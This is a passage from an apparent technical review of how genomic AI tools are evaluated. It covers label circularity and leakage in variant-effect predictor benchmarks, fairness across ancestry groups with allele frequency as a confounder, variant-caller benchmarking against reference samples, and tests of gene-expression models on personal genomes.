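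The labels are also uneven within proteins. Many proteins have disordered regions, which do not fold into a stable shape. According to Bulloni and colleagues, these regions hold 39.8% of ClinVar's benign missense variants but only 3.6% of its pathogenic ones. On these data, a model that detected only whether a position was disordered would have an AUC of about 0.68. That shortcut would still raise the model's score on a within-gene test for any protein with both ordered and disordered regions. A developer would need to report results for disordered regions separately to show whether the predictor can recognise the pathogenic variants there.

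### Labels that already contain a prediction

The infant's CYP1B1 variant, p.Ala237Glu, was classified as likely pathogenic only because of the point from PP3. If a laboratory submits that classification to ClinVar and a researcher later uses it to test the predictor that supplied the PP3 evidence, the predictor will appear correct. Removing the predictor's training variants from the test set doesn't solve this, because this variant may not have been among them.

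Rastogi and colleagues say this may have inflated their own results, but they could not measure it. They excluded "likely pathogenic" and "likely benign" variants, which removes cases like p.Ala237Glu, but a prediction can also contribute to a full pathogenic classification. The problem may be growing, since newer recommendations let some predictors count for more than the minimum level of evidence. Rastogi and colleagues ask clinical databases to record which evidence supported each classification. A tester could then remove the PP3 and BP4 points and keep only the variants whose class stayed the same.

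Allele frequency creates a similar circularity. Laboratories classify many variants as benign because they are common, and some predictors use allele frequency as an input. Such a predictor can match the benign labels by using the same evidence the laboratories used, in which case it adds little new information.

### Related sequences in pretraining

The training data of genomic foundation models usually includes the test proteins or their close relatives. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025), a preprint review, warns that this overlap can raise benchmark scores above the model's performance on unfamiliar sequences. It gives the example of DNABERT, a DNA model whose reported accuracy of 91.8% to 91.9% in finding protein-binding sites may partly reflect similarity between training and test sequences. The review gives no measurement of the effect's size.

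For clinical use, this route is probably less serious than the others. Pretraining on natural sequences involves no disease labels, so a model cannot learn from it which variants doctors have called pathogenic. Most patients' variants lie in known human proteins, whose normal sequences the model will have learned from anyway. The overlap matters more if a developer claims that the model works on unfamiliar proteins, or if the supposedly unlabelled model was later trained on some clinical data.

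### Splitting by gene

The usual way to avoid type 2 circularity is to put all variants of a gene into either the training set or the test set. Related genes also have to go in the same set, because a model can apply what it learned from one to the other. Bulloni and colleagues describe a common procedure in which software groups proteins by sequence similarity, for example above 50%, and assigns each whole group to one set.

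A new split of this kind requires retraining the model. For a finished predictor, *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* follows Grimm and colleagues in using two test sets. Each protein in the "pure" set has only pathogenic or only benign variants, while each protein in the "mixed" set has both. A model that has learned which genes usually have pathogenic variants does well on the pure set but loses that advantage on the mixed set.

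Another option is to keep equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants in each gene. In the invented example, this would leave five of each per gene and discard 180 of the 200 variants. The AUC of the model that uses only the gene's name would fall from 0.95 to 0.5. When Rastogi and colleagues balanced their real test set this way, 2,140 of the 10,456 variants remained. Many of the combined predictors did worse on the balanced set, but predictors trained without disease labels, including AlphaMissense and ESM1b, did not.

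Livesey and Marsh (2025), in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification performance*, consider it generally acceptable to test a predictor on genes from its training data if the tester uses different variants and calculates the result for each gene separately. Such a test is closer to the work of a laboratory running a cardiac panel, which will mostly see new variants in well-studied genes. A strict gene split tests whether the predictor would work in a gene with no labelled variants, which matters more for newly discovered disease genes.

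However, within-gene results are often imprecise. With gene A's 95 pathogenic and 5 benign variants, a genuine predictor with an AUC of 0.80 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.95.

### Newly classified variants and blind challenges

*Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation guidelines* is an early example of a split by date. It tested REVEL on ClinVar variants released from October 2015, when REVEL's training data ended. Splitting by date largely prevents type 1 circularity but does little to prevent type 2, since new variants keep appearing in the same genes. The AUC of 0.74 for the model that used only each gene's older labels came from a test split this way.

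Blind challenges go further by collecting predictions before the answers exist. The best known in this field is CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation. One of its challenges required teams to submit scores for all possible single-letter missense variants by October 2021. Rastogi and colleagues then collected 6,103 pathogenic and 4,353 benign variants that entered the databases between November 2021 and April 2023. They removed variants at any position with an earlier classification.

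Only 12 of the 60 predictors in the assessment were blind submissions. The organisers obtained the others separately, and for some, such as AlphaMissense, they downloaded the scores after the test variants had received their labels. They included these tools on the grounds that none had trained on clinical labels from after the deadline. AlphaMissense had the highest AUC (0.88) among the predictors that do not combine other tools' scores, and several others came within a few hundredths.

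The labels limit what the challenge can show. Only 47 of the ClinVar variants had agreeing classifications from more than one submitter. Many of the other pathogenic variants came from the Human Gene Mutation Database, which collects reports from the research literature. Every predictor did worse on that database's variants than on ClinVar's. Wrong labels in the literature may explain part of the difference, but ClinVar may also contain easier variants.

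Missing scores can also make a predictor look better than it is. EVE, a model trained on related sequences from many species, gave no score for 37% of the test set. When Rastogi and colleagues restricted the comparison to the 4,769 variants that every tool had scored, 23 of the 26 predictors they examined most closely did better. The variants that some tools skip therefore tend to be harder, and a fair report has to state how many variants each tool did not score.

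### Laboratory assays as test data

Deep mutational scanning avoids clinical labels. Researchers make thousands of versions of one protein, usually with one changed amino acid each, and measure how well each version works. In some assays, yeast cells depend on the human protein to grow, so slow growth indicates a damaging change.

Livesey and Marsh compared 97 predictors with assays of 36 human proteins, covering 207,460 amino acid changes. They excluded variants found in ClinVar or in gnomAD, a database of variants from the general population. For each protein, they measured how closely each predictor's ranking of the remaining variants matched the assay's. The best predictor for each protein had an average rank correlation of 0.58, ranging from about 0.3 to 0.8 across proteins. These figures may be slightly too high because, when a protein had several sets of assay results, Livesey and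 Marsh used the set that agreed best with the predictors overall.

They then tested 83 of the predictors on clinical variants in 819 proteins, deliberately keeping variants the predictors had been trained on. SNPred and MetaRNN, both trained on clinical labels, came first and second, up from 13th and 18th on the assays. Among predictors trained without any human variant data, performance rankings on the two benchmarks matched almost perfectly (correlation 0.978). For those trained on clinical labels, the correlation was 0.839, and many did better on the clinical variants than expected from their assay results.

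Livesey and Marsh attribute this advantage to circularity. The results for the two versions of VARITY support this explanation. Their developers also trained them on clinical labels but took steps to limit bias, and neither version showed the advantage. If the advantage came from learning something about disease that a yeast assay cannot measure, VARITY would probably have shown it too.

An assay may measure the wrong thing for a particular disease. A test of protein abundance, for example, could miss a variant that makes the protein overactive without changing its amount. A variant can also have a measurable effect without causing disease. *Why variant effect predictors and multiplexed assays agree and disagree* finds that predictors and assays mostly agree on clinically relevant variants and that the large disagreements reveal weaknesses in both, so a mismatch alone does not show that the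 predictor is wrong. Leakage is also starting to affect assay-based tests. Five of the 97 predictors had trained on assay data, so Livesey and Marsh had to exclude the proteins in that data when they scored those five.

Many developers use ProteinGym, a public collection of such assays that also includes 62,656 clinical missense variants from 2,525 genes. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* used the clinical set and avoided circularity by excluding REVEL, MetaRNN and four other predictors trained on clinical labels. Excluding them makes the comparison between the remaining models fairer, but a laboratory that relies on REVEL cannot use the results to judge its own tool.

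### How close these tests come to clinical use

Assays are a good way to choose between predictors, but their results do not translate directly into evidence about a patient's variant. Newly classified clinical variants are closer to what a laboratory needs, particularly if the tester reports each gene separately and examines performance at the error rates that matter for diagnosis. Rastogi and colleagues examined one such range, where at most 5% of benign variants are wrongly flagged as pathogenic. Some predictors ranked quite differently there. MISTIC, for instance, did well within this limit but poorly when the aim was to miss almost no pathogenic variants.

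Livesey and Marsh recommend taking benign variants from gnomAD, excluding any classified as pathogenic. Most of these are very rare, like the variants that laboratories struggle to classify, whereas many of the variants that ClinVar lists as benign are common enough to dismiss without a predictor. But gnomAD also contains some undiscovered pathogenic variants, especially for recessive diseases, in which people with one damaged copy of the gene are healthy. *Complementary Roles of Structure and Variant Effect Predictors in RyR1 Clinical Interpretation* therefore left out recessive variants when it tested 70 predictors on one gene, RYR1. Testing one gene removed type 2 circularity, but the tools trained on clinical labels could still have learned from the test variants.

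All of these benchmarks can use only variants that already have a label or an assay result, but laboratories most need predictions for variants that have neither. Variants that experts could classify may well be easier for software too. A laboratory could narrow this gap by storing the predictor's scores for its own uncertain variants and checking them once family studies or other new evidence settle some of the classifications. It would have to leave the prediction out of those classifications, and the wait could be long for variants found in only one family.

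## Testing across ancestry groups and allele frequencies

Uncertain variants are more common in people of non-European ancestry. *Using multiplexed functional data to reduce variant classification inequities in underrepresented populations* (Dawood, Fayer and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 29.8 per person of non-European ancestry and 24.3 per person of European ancestry.

One likely reason is that geneticists have mostly studied people of European ancestry. Henderson's *Bias and fairness in AI drug discovery* reports that in 2023 they made up 86.5% of participants in the GWAS Catalog, a public list of studies that link common variants to traits, while people of African ancestry made up 0.47%. gnomAD, where laboratories look up allele frequencies, also covers Europeans far better than other groups. A harmless variant that is common in a poorly covered population can therefore look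 rare, and the laboratory then lacks its simplest reason to call it benign.

A predictor trained on such data might also make more errors for patients of non-European ancestry. Comparing its accuracy between groups is not enough to find out, because the groups' test variants also differ in how rare they are.

### More uncertain variants and more to review

Dawood and colleagues used data from All of Us, an American research programme that collects volunteers' DNA and health records, and from two releases of gnomAD. They chose these collections because each has similar numbers of people of non-European and European ancestry (206,975 and 213,663 in total). The non-European group had more uncertain variants in every medical specialty examined, but slightly fewer known pathogenic variants (4.0 per person, compared with 4.3).

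Using a much stricter count, *The frequency of pathogenic variation in the All of Us cohort* found a pathogenic variant in 2.26% of participants of European ancestry, 1.62% of those of African ancestry and 1.32% of those in the Latino group. The paper attributes such differences mainly to limited knowledge of variants in non-European populations.

Dawood and colleagues examined what evidence could settle the uncertain variants in three cancer genes, BRCA1, TP53 and PTEN. When they added results from laboratory assays that test almost every possible change in a gene, the number of uncertain variants fell from 604 to 140 in the non-European group and from 480 to 145 in the European group. They then removed one kind of evidence at a time to see whether a settled variant became uncertain again. By this measure, computer predictions were essential in 37.3% of non-European cases and 49.8% of European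 ones. The assays were essential about equally often in both groups (63.9% and 64.9%).

The team suspects that a lack of diverse training data has biased the predictors. Part of the difference may instead arise because some variants have more evidence than they need. Such a variant keeps its classification when one piece of evidence is removed, so no single piece counts as essential. In the non-European group, 54 variants reached the full benign class, compared with 4 in the European group. The result comes from only three genes and does not show that the predictors scored non-European variants wrongly.

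Evidence from patients is mixed. *Equity in genome sequencing for rare disease diagnosis*, published in August 2026, analysed 29,405 patients from the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project. The filtering software left 2.77 times as many variants to review in the East African group as in the European group (95% interval 2.33 to 3.29), and each variant on the review list had about a third of the European group's odds of being recorded as the diagnosis. But the share of patients who received a diagnosis was similar across groups after adjustment (p = 0.165). Dawood and colleagues cite two earlier studies, Deciphering Developmental Disorders and NYCKidSeq, in which patients of non-European ancestry were less likely to receive a diagnosis. None of these results isolates the contribution of a variant effect predictor.

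### Signs of bias in the predictors

In the preprint *Pervasive ancestry bias in variant effect predictors* (2024), Pathak, Bora and colleagues examined whether predictors' scores are distributed differently in different ancestry groups. According to a summary in *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification* (Hoffing, Zeiberg and colleagues, preprint, February 2026), they found that scores differed by ancestry for some models trained or evaluated on labelled variants from databases such as ClinVar. Differences were smaller for tools trained on data without population information, such as results from laboratory assays.

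One would expect this pattern if the bias came from the labels. However, a difference in scores isn't necessarily an error. If people in one group carry more harmless variants, their average score should be closer to harmless.

Score differences can also come from the reference genome. *The deleterious mutation load is insensitive to recent population history* (2013) describes this problem in PolyPhen-2, an older predictor. PolyPhen-2 labelled almost no variants as damaging at positions where the reference genome carries the newer version of a DNA letter. The variants it called damaging had a substantially higher average frequency in African Americans than in European Americans, but the averages were virtually identical after correction.

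Some newer models learn directly from population data. *Deep generative modeling of the human proteome*, a preprint, describes popEVE, which was trained partly to predict which variants appear in UK Biobank, where more than 90% of participants have European ancestry. A harmless variant found mainly in West Africa would usually count as absent. The effect on any one score may be small, because popEVE learns a general relation between evolutionary scores and presence in the database.

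Direct comparisons of accuracy give conflicting results. *Evaluating variant pathogenicity prediction tools to establish African inclusive guidelines* (2025) tested 54 tools on African and European data. With labels from ClinVar, the tools found 77% of the pathogenic variants in the African data and 74% in the European data. With labels from InterVar, a program that applies the ACMG/AMP rules automatically, the gap reversed, with 66% found in the African data and 71% in the European data. InterVar's labels are a weak standard for testing these tools because the rules it applies include computer predictions. The same study lists REVEL among the tools that performed best only in the European data.

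*Benchmarking computational variant effect predictors by their ability to infer human traits* avoids clinical labels by testing how well predictors' scores relate to people's measured traits. AlphaMissense ranked first in both UK Biobank and All of Us, and the overall rankings were similar. More than half of All of Us participants identify as members of racial or ethnic minorities. Similar rankings help a laboratory choose between tools, but all the tools could be less accurate in one group without the rankings changing.

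### Allele frequency as a confounder

Suppose a predictor is right about 95% of very rare variants and 80% of less rare ones, whichever group the variants come from. Two groups' test sets contain different mixtures (invented figures):

| Group | Very rare | Less rare | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% = 92% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 80% = 86% |

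The predictor appears less accurate in group B overall, but it is equally accurate in both groups at any given allele frequency. Allele frequency is a confounder here because it differs between the groups and also affects accuracy.

Real test sets differ in this way partly because of sample size. Databases record more very rare variants when they cover more people, and they cover Europeans best. Very rare variants are also more often harmful, since natural selection tends to remove harmful variants before they spread.

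Hoffing and colleagues studied this confounding with DNA from UK Biobank. They took missense variants with an allele frequency below 1% in every ancestry group, in 4,780 genes linked to disease. They scored the variants with REVEL, AlphaMissense and MutPred2, a predictor that three of the preprint's nine authors helped develop. The table gives averages per person:

| Ancestry group | Participants | Rare missense variants | Variants with strong PP3 evidence |
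|---|---|---|---|
| African | 6,334 | 161 | 1.7 |
| Central/South Asian | 8,542 | 125 | 1.8 |
| East Asian | 2,637 | 119 | 1.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 1,514 | 113 | 1.6 |
| European | 406,951 | 94 | 1.8 |
| Admixed American | 963 | 90 | 1.6 |

The preprint gives the total as 425,978 people, which matches the table only without the Admixed American group.

People of African ancestry carried far more rare missense variants than Europeans, but the number of variants with strong evidence of pathogenicity was nearly the same in every group. A predictor that often misclassified harmless African variants as harmful would probably have produced a higher count in that group. But similar counts do not show that the predictors flagged the right variants. The participants were volunteers, not patients awaiting a diagnosis, and the team did not check whether the flagged variants had made anyone ill.

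Groups differed more in the number of variants whose scores were too inconclusive for either PP3 or BP4. The average ranged from 22.3 per person in the Admixed American group to 34.9 in the African group.

To measure accuracy, the team used classified variants from ClinVar and the Human Gene Mutation Database, and removed those in the training data of REVEL and MutPred2. The two variant databases do not record ancestry, so the team assigned each variant to every group in which gnomAD had recorded it. They then compared the AUC for the European group with the AUC for every other group.

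With all allele frequencies pooled, nearly all of the 15 comparisons (three predictors, five groups) showed a statistically significant difference. Within separate frequency bins, only 5 of 42 comparisons were significant after correction for the number of tests. AUC dropped sharply as allele frequency rose, and the European test set had more of the very rare variants on which the predictors did best.

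### How strong the evidence of fairness is

Hoffing and colleagues conclude that the tools are broadly fair and that laboratories can rely on them regardless of a patient's ancestry. Their results are good evidence that a pooled comparison exaggerates the gap between groups, but weaker evidence that no gap exists.

A comparison with few variants can easily miss a real difference. The team drew 1,000 random resamples of the data and counted how often the other group's AUC exceeded the European one. At the corrected threshold, a difference counted as significant only if this happened in at most two resamples. This strict threshold prevents false alarms, but a small group's AUC varies so much between resamples that a gap of several points might not count as significant. A tester who wants to show equal performance should instead set the largest acceptable gap in advance and check that the whole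 confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit.

Hoffing and colleagues acknowledge that allele frequencies are less accurate for small groups. In gnomAD, the largest group is more than 100 times the size of the smallest. Suppose a database covers 1,000 people from one population, and so 2,000 copies of each chromosome. A variant seen once gets an estimated frequency of 1/2,000, or 0.05%, even if its true frequency is ten times lower. It may then be binned with more common variants, which are harder to score. Such misplaced variants could raise the small group's AUC in that bin and hide a weakness.

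Assigning variants to several groups also makes the groups' results look more alike. A variant recorded in both Europeans and East Asians has the same label and score in both test sets, so it cannot reveal a difference between them. The team left out variants absent from gnomAD. Diagnostic laboratories often find such variants, probably more often in patients from populations that gnomAD barely covers.

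The African group had more undecided variants because people in it had more rare missense variants to score. About 22% of those variants received neither code, compared with about 25% in the Admixed American group, which is consistent with the finding of similar accuracy. In a clinic, patients of African ancestry would still have more variants that the prediction can't help to settle.

Similarly, in the invented example, the predictor is wrong about 14% of group B's variants and 8% of group A's, and allele frequency fully explains this gap. Sorting variants by frequency shows that the developer needs to improve predictions for less rare variants, but group B will have more errors until that happens.

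### Which kind of equality to test

A tester could define fairness across ancestry groups as equal error rates, an equal chance that a flagged variant is truly pathogenic, or equal numbers of flagged variants per person. Hoffing and colleagues note that a predictor generally cannot meet all the major fairness criteria at once.

In an invented example, two groups each have 1,000 rare variants, of which 20 are pathogenic in group A and 10 in group B. In both groups, the predictor gives PP3 to 80% of the pathogenic variants and 5% of the benign ones.

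| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic variants with PP3 | 16 of 20 | 8 of 10 |
| Benign variants with PP3 | 49 of 980 | about 50 of 990 |
| Share of PP3 variants that are pathogenic | 25% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of PP3 | 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 | 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 |

The predictor has the same error rates in both groups, but a PP3 variant is more likely to be pathogenic in group A because pathogenic variants are more common there. A stricter threshold for group B could raise the share of its PP3 variants that are pathogenic from 14% to 25%, but the predictor would then usually miss more of that group's pathogenic variants.

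Equal error rates are the better requirement for evidence codes, because the weight of PP3 depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the same in both groups. The other criteria still matter for planning, since a low share of true findings means more follow-up work for each diagnosis.

Biased labels can distort any of these measures. In 2025, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues developed a correction that uses unlabelled variants as well as labelled ones, and found only minor differences between broad ancestry groups for one predictor. According to Hoffing and colleagues, the correction works for only two of the seven predictors currently recommended for clinical use, because it needs a predictor's internal representation of each variant.

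### Why polygenic scores transfer less well

Polygenic scores, such as those for eye pressure that D'Amour and colleagues tested, have a clearer ancestry problem than missense predictors. *From Genotype to Phenotype* (2021) attributes this problem partly to tags, which are variants that predict a trait only because people tend to inherit them with the causal variant.

In an invented example, a causal variant raises eye pressure by one unit. In the training population, 90% of chromosomes with the tag also carry the causal variant, and no chromosomes without the tag do, so the tag receives a weight of 0.9. In another population, only half of the chromosomes with the tag carry the causal variant, so the correct weight would be 0.5. The score would overestimate the tag's effect there even if the causal variant has the same effect in both populations. A missense predictor avoids this problem because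 it scores the amino acid change itself.

Das and Cui (2026), in *Bridging ancestry gaps in genomic risk prediction with tabular foundation models*, cite evidence that the accuracy of polygenic scores often declines smoothly with genetic distance from the training sample, even within a single ancestry group. A variant's effect on a trait can also differ between populations. Das and Cui tested whether tabular foundation models, large models pretrained on many tables of data, could reduce the loss of accuracy. They started with TabPFN, which takes a table of people with known diagnoses and predicts the diagnoses of others without being retrained.

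They compared each smaller ancestry group with the group that had the most training data, using two measures:

sample availability gap = 1 − (training samples in the smaller group ÷ training samples in the largest group)

relative performance gap = (AUC in the largest group − AUC in the smaller group) ÷ AUC in the largest group

Suppose a model is trained on 2,000 samples from one ancestry group and 40,000 from another, and its AUCs for the two groups are 0.63 and 0.70 (invented figures). Relative to the larger value, the gap is 0.95 in sample size and 0.10 in AUC. The AUC gap understates the difference in performance because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The model's advantage over guessing is 0.20 in the group with more samples and 0.13 in the other, which is about a third less.

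Das and Cui used one release of All of Us for training and tested on people who joined later, so nobody used to select the variants was in the test set. TabPFN lost less accuracy in small groups than two conventional methods, but performed poorly when variants' effects changed with ancestry. They therefore trained it further on 190 synthetic tasks in which effects varied with ancestry. When they gave the new model only European examples, its performance was much more stable as genetic distance increased than that of elastic net, a standard regression method.

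The new model is a research prototype, and stable accuracy can still be too low for clinical use. The performance figures have 60% confidence intervals, which miss the true value about four times in ten, so they only weakly support small differences between models. Das and Cui tested predictions of disease risk from many variants at once, so their results do not show whether such training would improve missense predictors.

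### What an ancestry test should report

A laboratory considering a missense predictor needs more than a single AUC for each ancestry group. The list below is a proposal based on the problems above, not a professional standard.

| Information to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| How the tester assigned ancestry, and how many people fitted no group | Group labels fit people of mixed ancestry poorly |
| Numbers of pathogenic and benign variants in each group and frequency bin | Small numbers can hide a real difference |
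| Results for all frequencies together and for each bin, with 95% intervals | The pooled result includes the effect of allele frequency, and the bins help to separate it from ancestry |
| Separate results for variants absent from population databases | Laboratories often have to classify such variants |
| Shares of pathogenic and benign variants that receive PP3 and BP4 | Equal AUCs do not guarantee equal error rates at the laboratory's thresholds |
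| Average numbers of variants per person with PP3, BP4 and neither code | Similar accuracy per variant can still leave some patients with more undecided variants |

For models that read long stretches of DNA, the tester should also say whether the software used the patient's own sequence. The preprint *Genetic background shapes AI-predicted variant effects* (Schilder, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that software usually scores a variant within a single reference genome, although a person's other variants can change that variant's effect.

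The number of variants needed is a practical obstacle. The specification for the cardiac panel allowed a difference of 5 percentage points between groups in the share of benign variants that receive PP3. If the true share is 10% in both groups, a test with 50 benign variants per group can measure the difference only to within about 12 points. About 300 per group would narrow this to 5 points. Testing six ancestry groups in three frequency bins would then take about 5,400 benign variants, counting a variant once for each group in which it appears. Few gene panels will have that many with reliable classifications.

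Laboratory assays could supply some of the missing data, since they also cover variants from populations with few clinical classifications. If the assay suits the disease, a tester could select variants recorded in an underrepresented group and compare the predictor's scores with the assay results.

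## Testing with realistic changes to the input

A tester can also keep the patient the same and change the data that describe the patient. Such changes occur in practice when laboratories replace their sequencing machines, read each stretch of DNA fewer times to save money, or receive referral letters that omit many symptoms. Before the test, the tester must write down whether the change should alter the correct answer, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a changed output is a failure.

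### When the answer should change

An edit to the input is label-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and label-changing if it doesn't. Small edits to photographs are nearly always label-preserving, since a slightly darker picture of a skin lesion still shows the same lesion. A one-letter edit to DNA can be either.

In the gene HBB, which encodes part of haemoglobin, the letters GAG at one position code for glutamic acid. Changing the last letter to A gives GAA, which also codes for glutamic acid. Changing the middle letter to T gives GTG, which codes for valine, and a person with two copies of that change has sickle cell disease. A model that gave all three sequences the same score would be completely stable under these changes but would fail to detect the one that causes disease.

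A DNA change that leaves the amino acid the same can still disrupt splicing, so testers who label every such change harmless will sometimes penalise a model for a correct warning.

Two figures are needed to summarise the results:

stability = share of label-preserving edits after which the result stays the same

response = share of label-changing edits after which the result moves in the right direction

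A program that gives every variant the same score has a stability of 100% and a response of 0%.

Some changes only remove information. If a laboratory reads each position 10 times instead of 30, the patient has the same variants, but the software has less evidence for them. A good variant caller would then make the same call with less confidence, or make no call.

Stable accuracy after a change to the input can be a sign of a fault. The preprint *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (Fang, Fesser and Kakade, 2026) describes an experiment that shuffled the DNA sequences given to BioReason, which connects a DNA model to a language model. Shuffling destroys most of the information in a sequence, so disease predictions that relied on it should have become much worse. BioReason's accuracy barely changed, because the model also receives text about genes and pathways.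 When the text and the biological input pointed to different answers, BioReason and its protein counterpart, BioReason-Pro, gave the answer that matched the text in at least 97.9% of cases.

Fang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of Evo 2, the DNA model inside BioReason, and the classifier could predict the diseases. Evo 2's output therefore contained useful information, but BioReason made little use of it. The other four systems in the study did benefit from their biological inputs. A developer who tested BioReason only for stability would have recorded the shuffling result as a pass.

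### Variant callers and reference samples

Variant calling is the easiest step to test this way, because the Genome in a Bottle project, hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supplies samples with known variants. The most widely used sample is HG002. NIST distributes DNA from a single large batch of cells, so different laboratories can sequence the same genome. Changing the sequencing machine, depth or software does not change the true variants, so these changes are label-preserving.

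For each sample, the project publishes a list of variants and a map of the regions where it considers the list reliable. Errors outside these regions do not count, so a variant caller's score depends on how much difficult DNA the map includes.

The precisionFDA Truth Challenges, public competitions on a platform of the US Food and Drug Administration, showed how large this effect is. In 2016, participants called variants in two samples, including HG002, whose true variants were still unpublished. The map covered 85% of HG002's genome at the time, mostly the easier parts, and 92% by the second challenge in 2020. In *PrecisionFDA Truth Challenge V2*, Olson, Wagner and colleagues (2022) rescored the 2016 winners' unchanged results with the larger map, and the error rates for single-letter variants rose as much as tenfold. If variants were spread evenly over the genome, a tenfold rise would mean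 errors were more than 100 times as frequent in the added 7% as in the rest.

In the second challenge, 20 teams submitted 64 sets of results from three sequencing technologies. Illumina machines read fragments of about 150 letters, PacBio HiFi machines about 15,000, and Oxford Nanopore machines often more than 40,000. The table gives the best F1 score in each category, so the figures in one row may come from different teams' software. Difficult-to-map regions closely resemble other parts of the genome. The MHC is a cluster of immune genes that differ greatly between people.

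| Sequencing data | All benchmark regions | Difficult-to-map regions | MHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina | 0.997 | 0.969 | 0.992 |
| PacBio HiFi | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Oxford Nanopore | 0.965 | 0.983 | 0.972 |
| Several technologies combined | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.998 |

For Illumina data, the shortfall from a perfect score is about ten times as large in difficult-to-map regions (0.031) as overall (0.003). Nanopore data score higher in the difficult-to-map regions than overall because the benchmark's difficult-to-map part leaves out long runs of one repeated letter, where nanopore reads are prone to errors.

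Two callers with similar overall scores can also fail in different places. For single-letter variants, DeepVariant scored 99.57% on Illumina data, and a version adapted to nanopore data scored 99.64%. But their performance differed more than 100-fold in some kinds of region. The Illumina version was better in short repeats, and the nanopore version in long duplicated stretches. For short insertions and deletions, the Illumina version scored 99.59% and the nanopore version 72.54%. A laboratory that switched from Illumina to nanopore based on the single-letter scores would miss many short insertions and deletions.

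Olson and colleagues also looked for callers that had adapted too closely to one sample. Participants could train on HG002, but the new lists for his parents were still secret. The team compared the two results:

error-rate ratio = (1 − F1 on the parents) ÷ (1 − F1 on the son)

A ratio above 1 means more errors on the parents' genomes than on the son's. The median for Illumina submissions was 1.06, with a range of 0.98 to 4.38. Ratios were generally higher for machine-learning callers that used PacBio data or several technologies, including the best performers. The ratio also depends on data quality, and for nanopore it fell below 1 because the parents' genomes had nearly twice the son's coverage. The parents are also not fully unseen samples, since the son inherited his variants from them.

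Later versions of the benchmark still had gaps. *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*, by Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026), notes that the widely used version 4.2.1 excludes both sex chromosomes and 12% of the other chromosomes. Newer lists still leave out 122 medically relevant genes. The team therefore sequenced both copies of HG002's genome almost completely and found no detectable errors in 99.4% of the result.

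With the whole genome as the standard, Hansen and colleagues could count the errors per letter. They ran DeepVariant on PacBio HiFi reads, inserted the variants it found into the reference genome, and compared the result with HG002's real sequence. They expressed accuracy on a logarithmic scale:

Q = −10 × log₁₀(errors per letter)

The reconstructed genome covered about 93% of the real one, with one error in every 5,000 to 10,000 letters (Q37 to Q40). A genome assembled directly from reads, without a reference, covered 99.94%, with about one error in 126,000 letters (Q51). Scores near 0.999 on the older benchmarks therefore describe the parts of the genome where variant callers do best. These error rates cannot be converted into F1, which counts only variants.

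Recent tests of AI callers on nanopore data vary the depth, which is the average number of times the machine reads each position. *Leveraging ONT move table values for signal aware variant calling*, published in August 2026, used chromosome 20 of HG003, which neither Clair3 v2 nor DeepVariant had trained on. At a depth of 10, their F1 scores for single-letter variants were 98.4% and 97.4%. At 20 or more, every caller tested exceeded 99%. For insertions and deletions, Clair3 v2 had the best scores, but they rose only from 74.9% at a depth of 10 to 88.7% at 50. A laboratory could use these results to set a minimum depth for single-letter variants, but more depth alone would not make calls of insertions and deletions as accurate.

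One of the other callers, Dorado Variant, was at a disadvantage because its released model was built for data from an earlier version of the software that turns the machine's electrical signal into letters. A routine software update can thus create a distribution shift even if the laboratory keeps the same machine.

Changing the sequencing centre seems to matter less. In *Benchmarking of Oxford Nanopore whole genome sequencing*, another study from August 2026, three Canadian centres sequenced the same sample on nanopore machines and got nearly the same F1 scores. Each centre found between 98.57% and 98.82% of the single-letter variants, compared with 98.53% for an Illumina machine.

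The reference genome is also an input, and replacing it with a pangenome can reduce errors. A pangenome combines the sequences of many people, so a patient's DNA is more likely to resemble some part of it. *HPRC2*, a 2026 paper on one such reference, reports 36% to 52.4% fewer errors than with the standard reference, depending on the sequencing technology. All of these results come from a few well-studied genomes. A caller may do worse on a patient whose ancestry those genomes do not represent, or on a poor-quality clinical sample.

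### Personal genomes

Sequence-to-expression models predict from DNA how active a gene is. Developers usually test whether the model can tell active genes from inactive ones in the reference genome. Interpreting a patient's variant is a different task, because the model has to predict how one gene differs between people. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be:

| Gene activity | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
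|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A, measured | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Gene A, predicted | 120 | 110 | 100 |
| Gene B, measured | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Gene B, predicted | 12 | 11 | 10 |

The model correctly predicts that gene A is much more active than gene B in all three people, but within each gene, it ranks the people in the reverse of their actual order of activity.

In 2023, two teams found that real models often did this. Both inserted people's own genetic variants into the reference sequence and compared the predictions with gene activity measured in the same people. These edits change the correct label, which is known from the measurements.

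In *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023) used brain tissue from 839 people to test Enformer, then the leading model. Enformer takes in 196,608 DNA letters around the start of a gene. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with average measured activity across genes, but when the researchers compared predicted and measured activity across people for each gene, the mean correlation for 6,825 genes was 0.01.

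Enformer did very well on some genes and poorly on others. For DDX11, it identified the single variant that causes most of the variation between people, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with measured activity. For GSTM3, the correlation was −0.49, so people with higher predicted activity tended to have lower measured activity. Predictions were significantly correlated with measurements for 598 genes, but the direction was wrong for 195 of these (33%), compared with about 50% expected from guessing. In a separate check on 184 genes with known causal variants, the direction was wrong for 43%, only slightly better than guessing.

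The label-preserving checks did not reveal this problem. When Sasse and colleagues averaged Enformer's predictions over slightly shifted sequences and over both DNA strands, about 96% of the significant correlations kept the same direction, including for genes where that direction was wrong.

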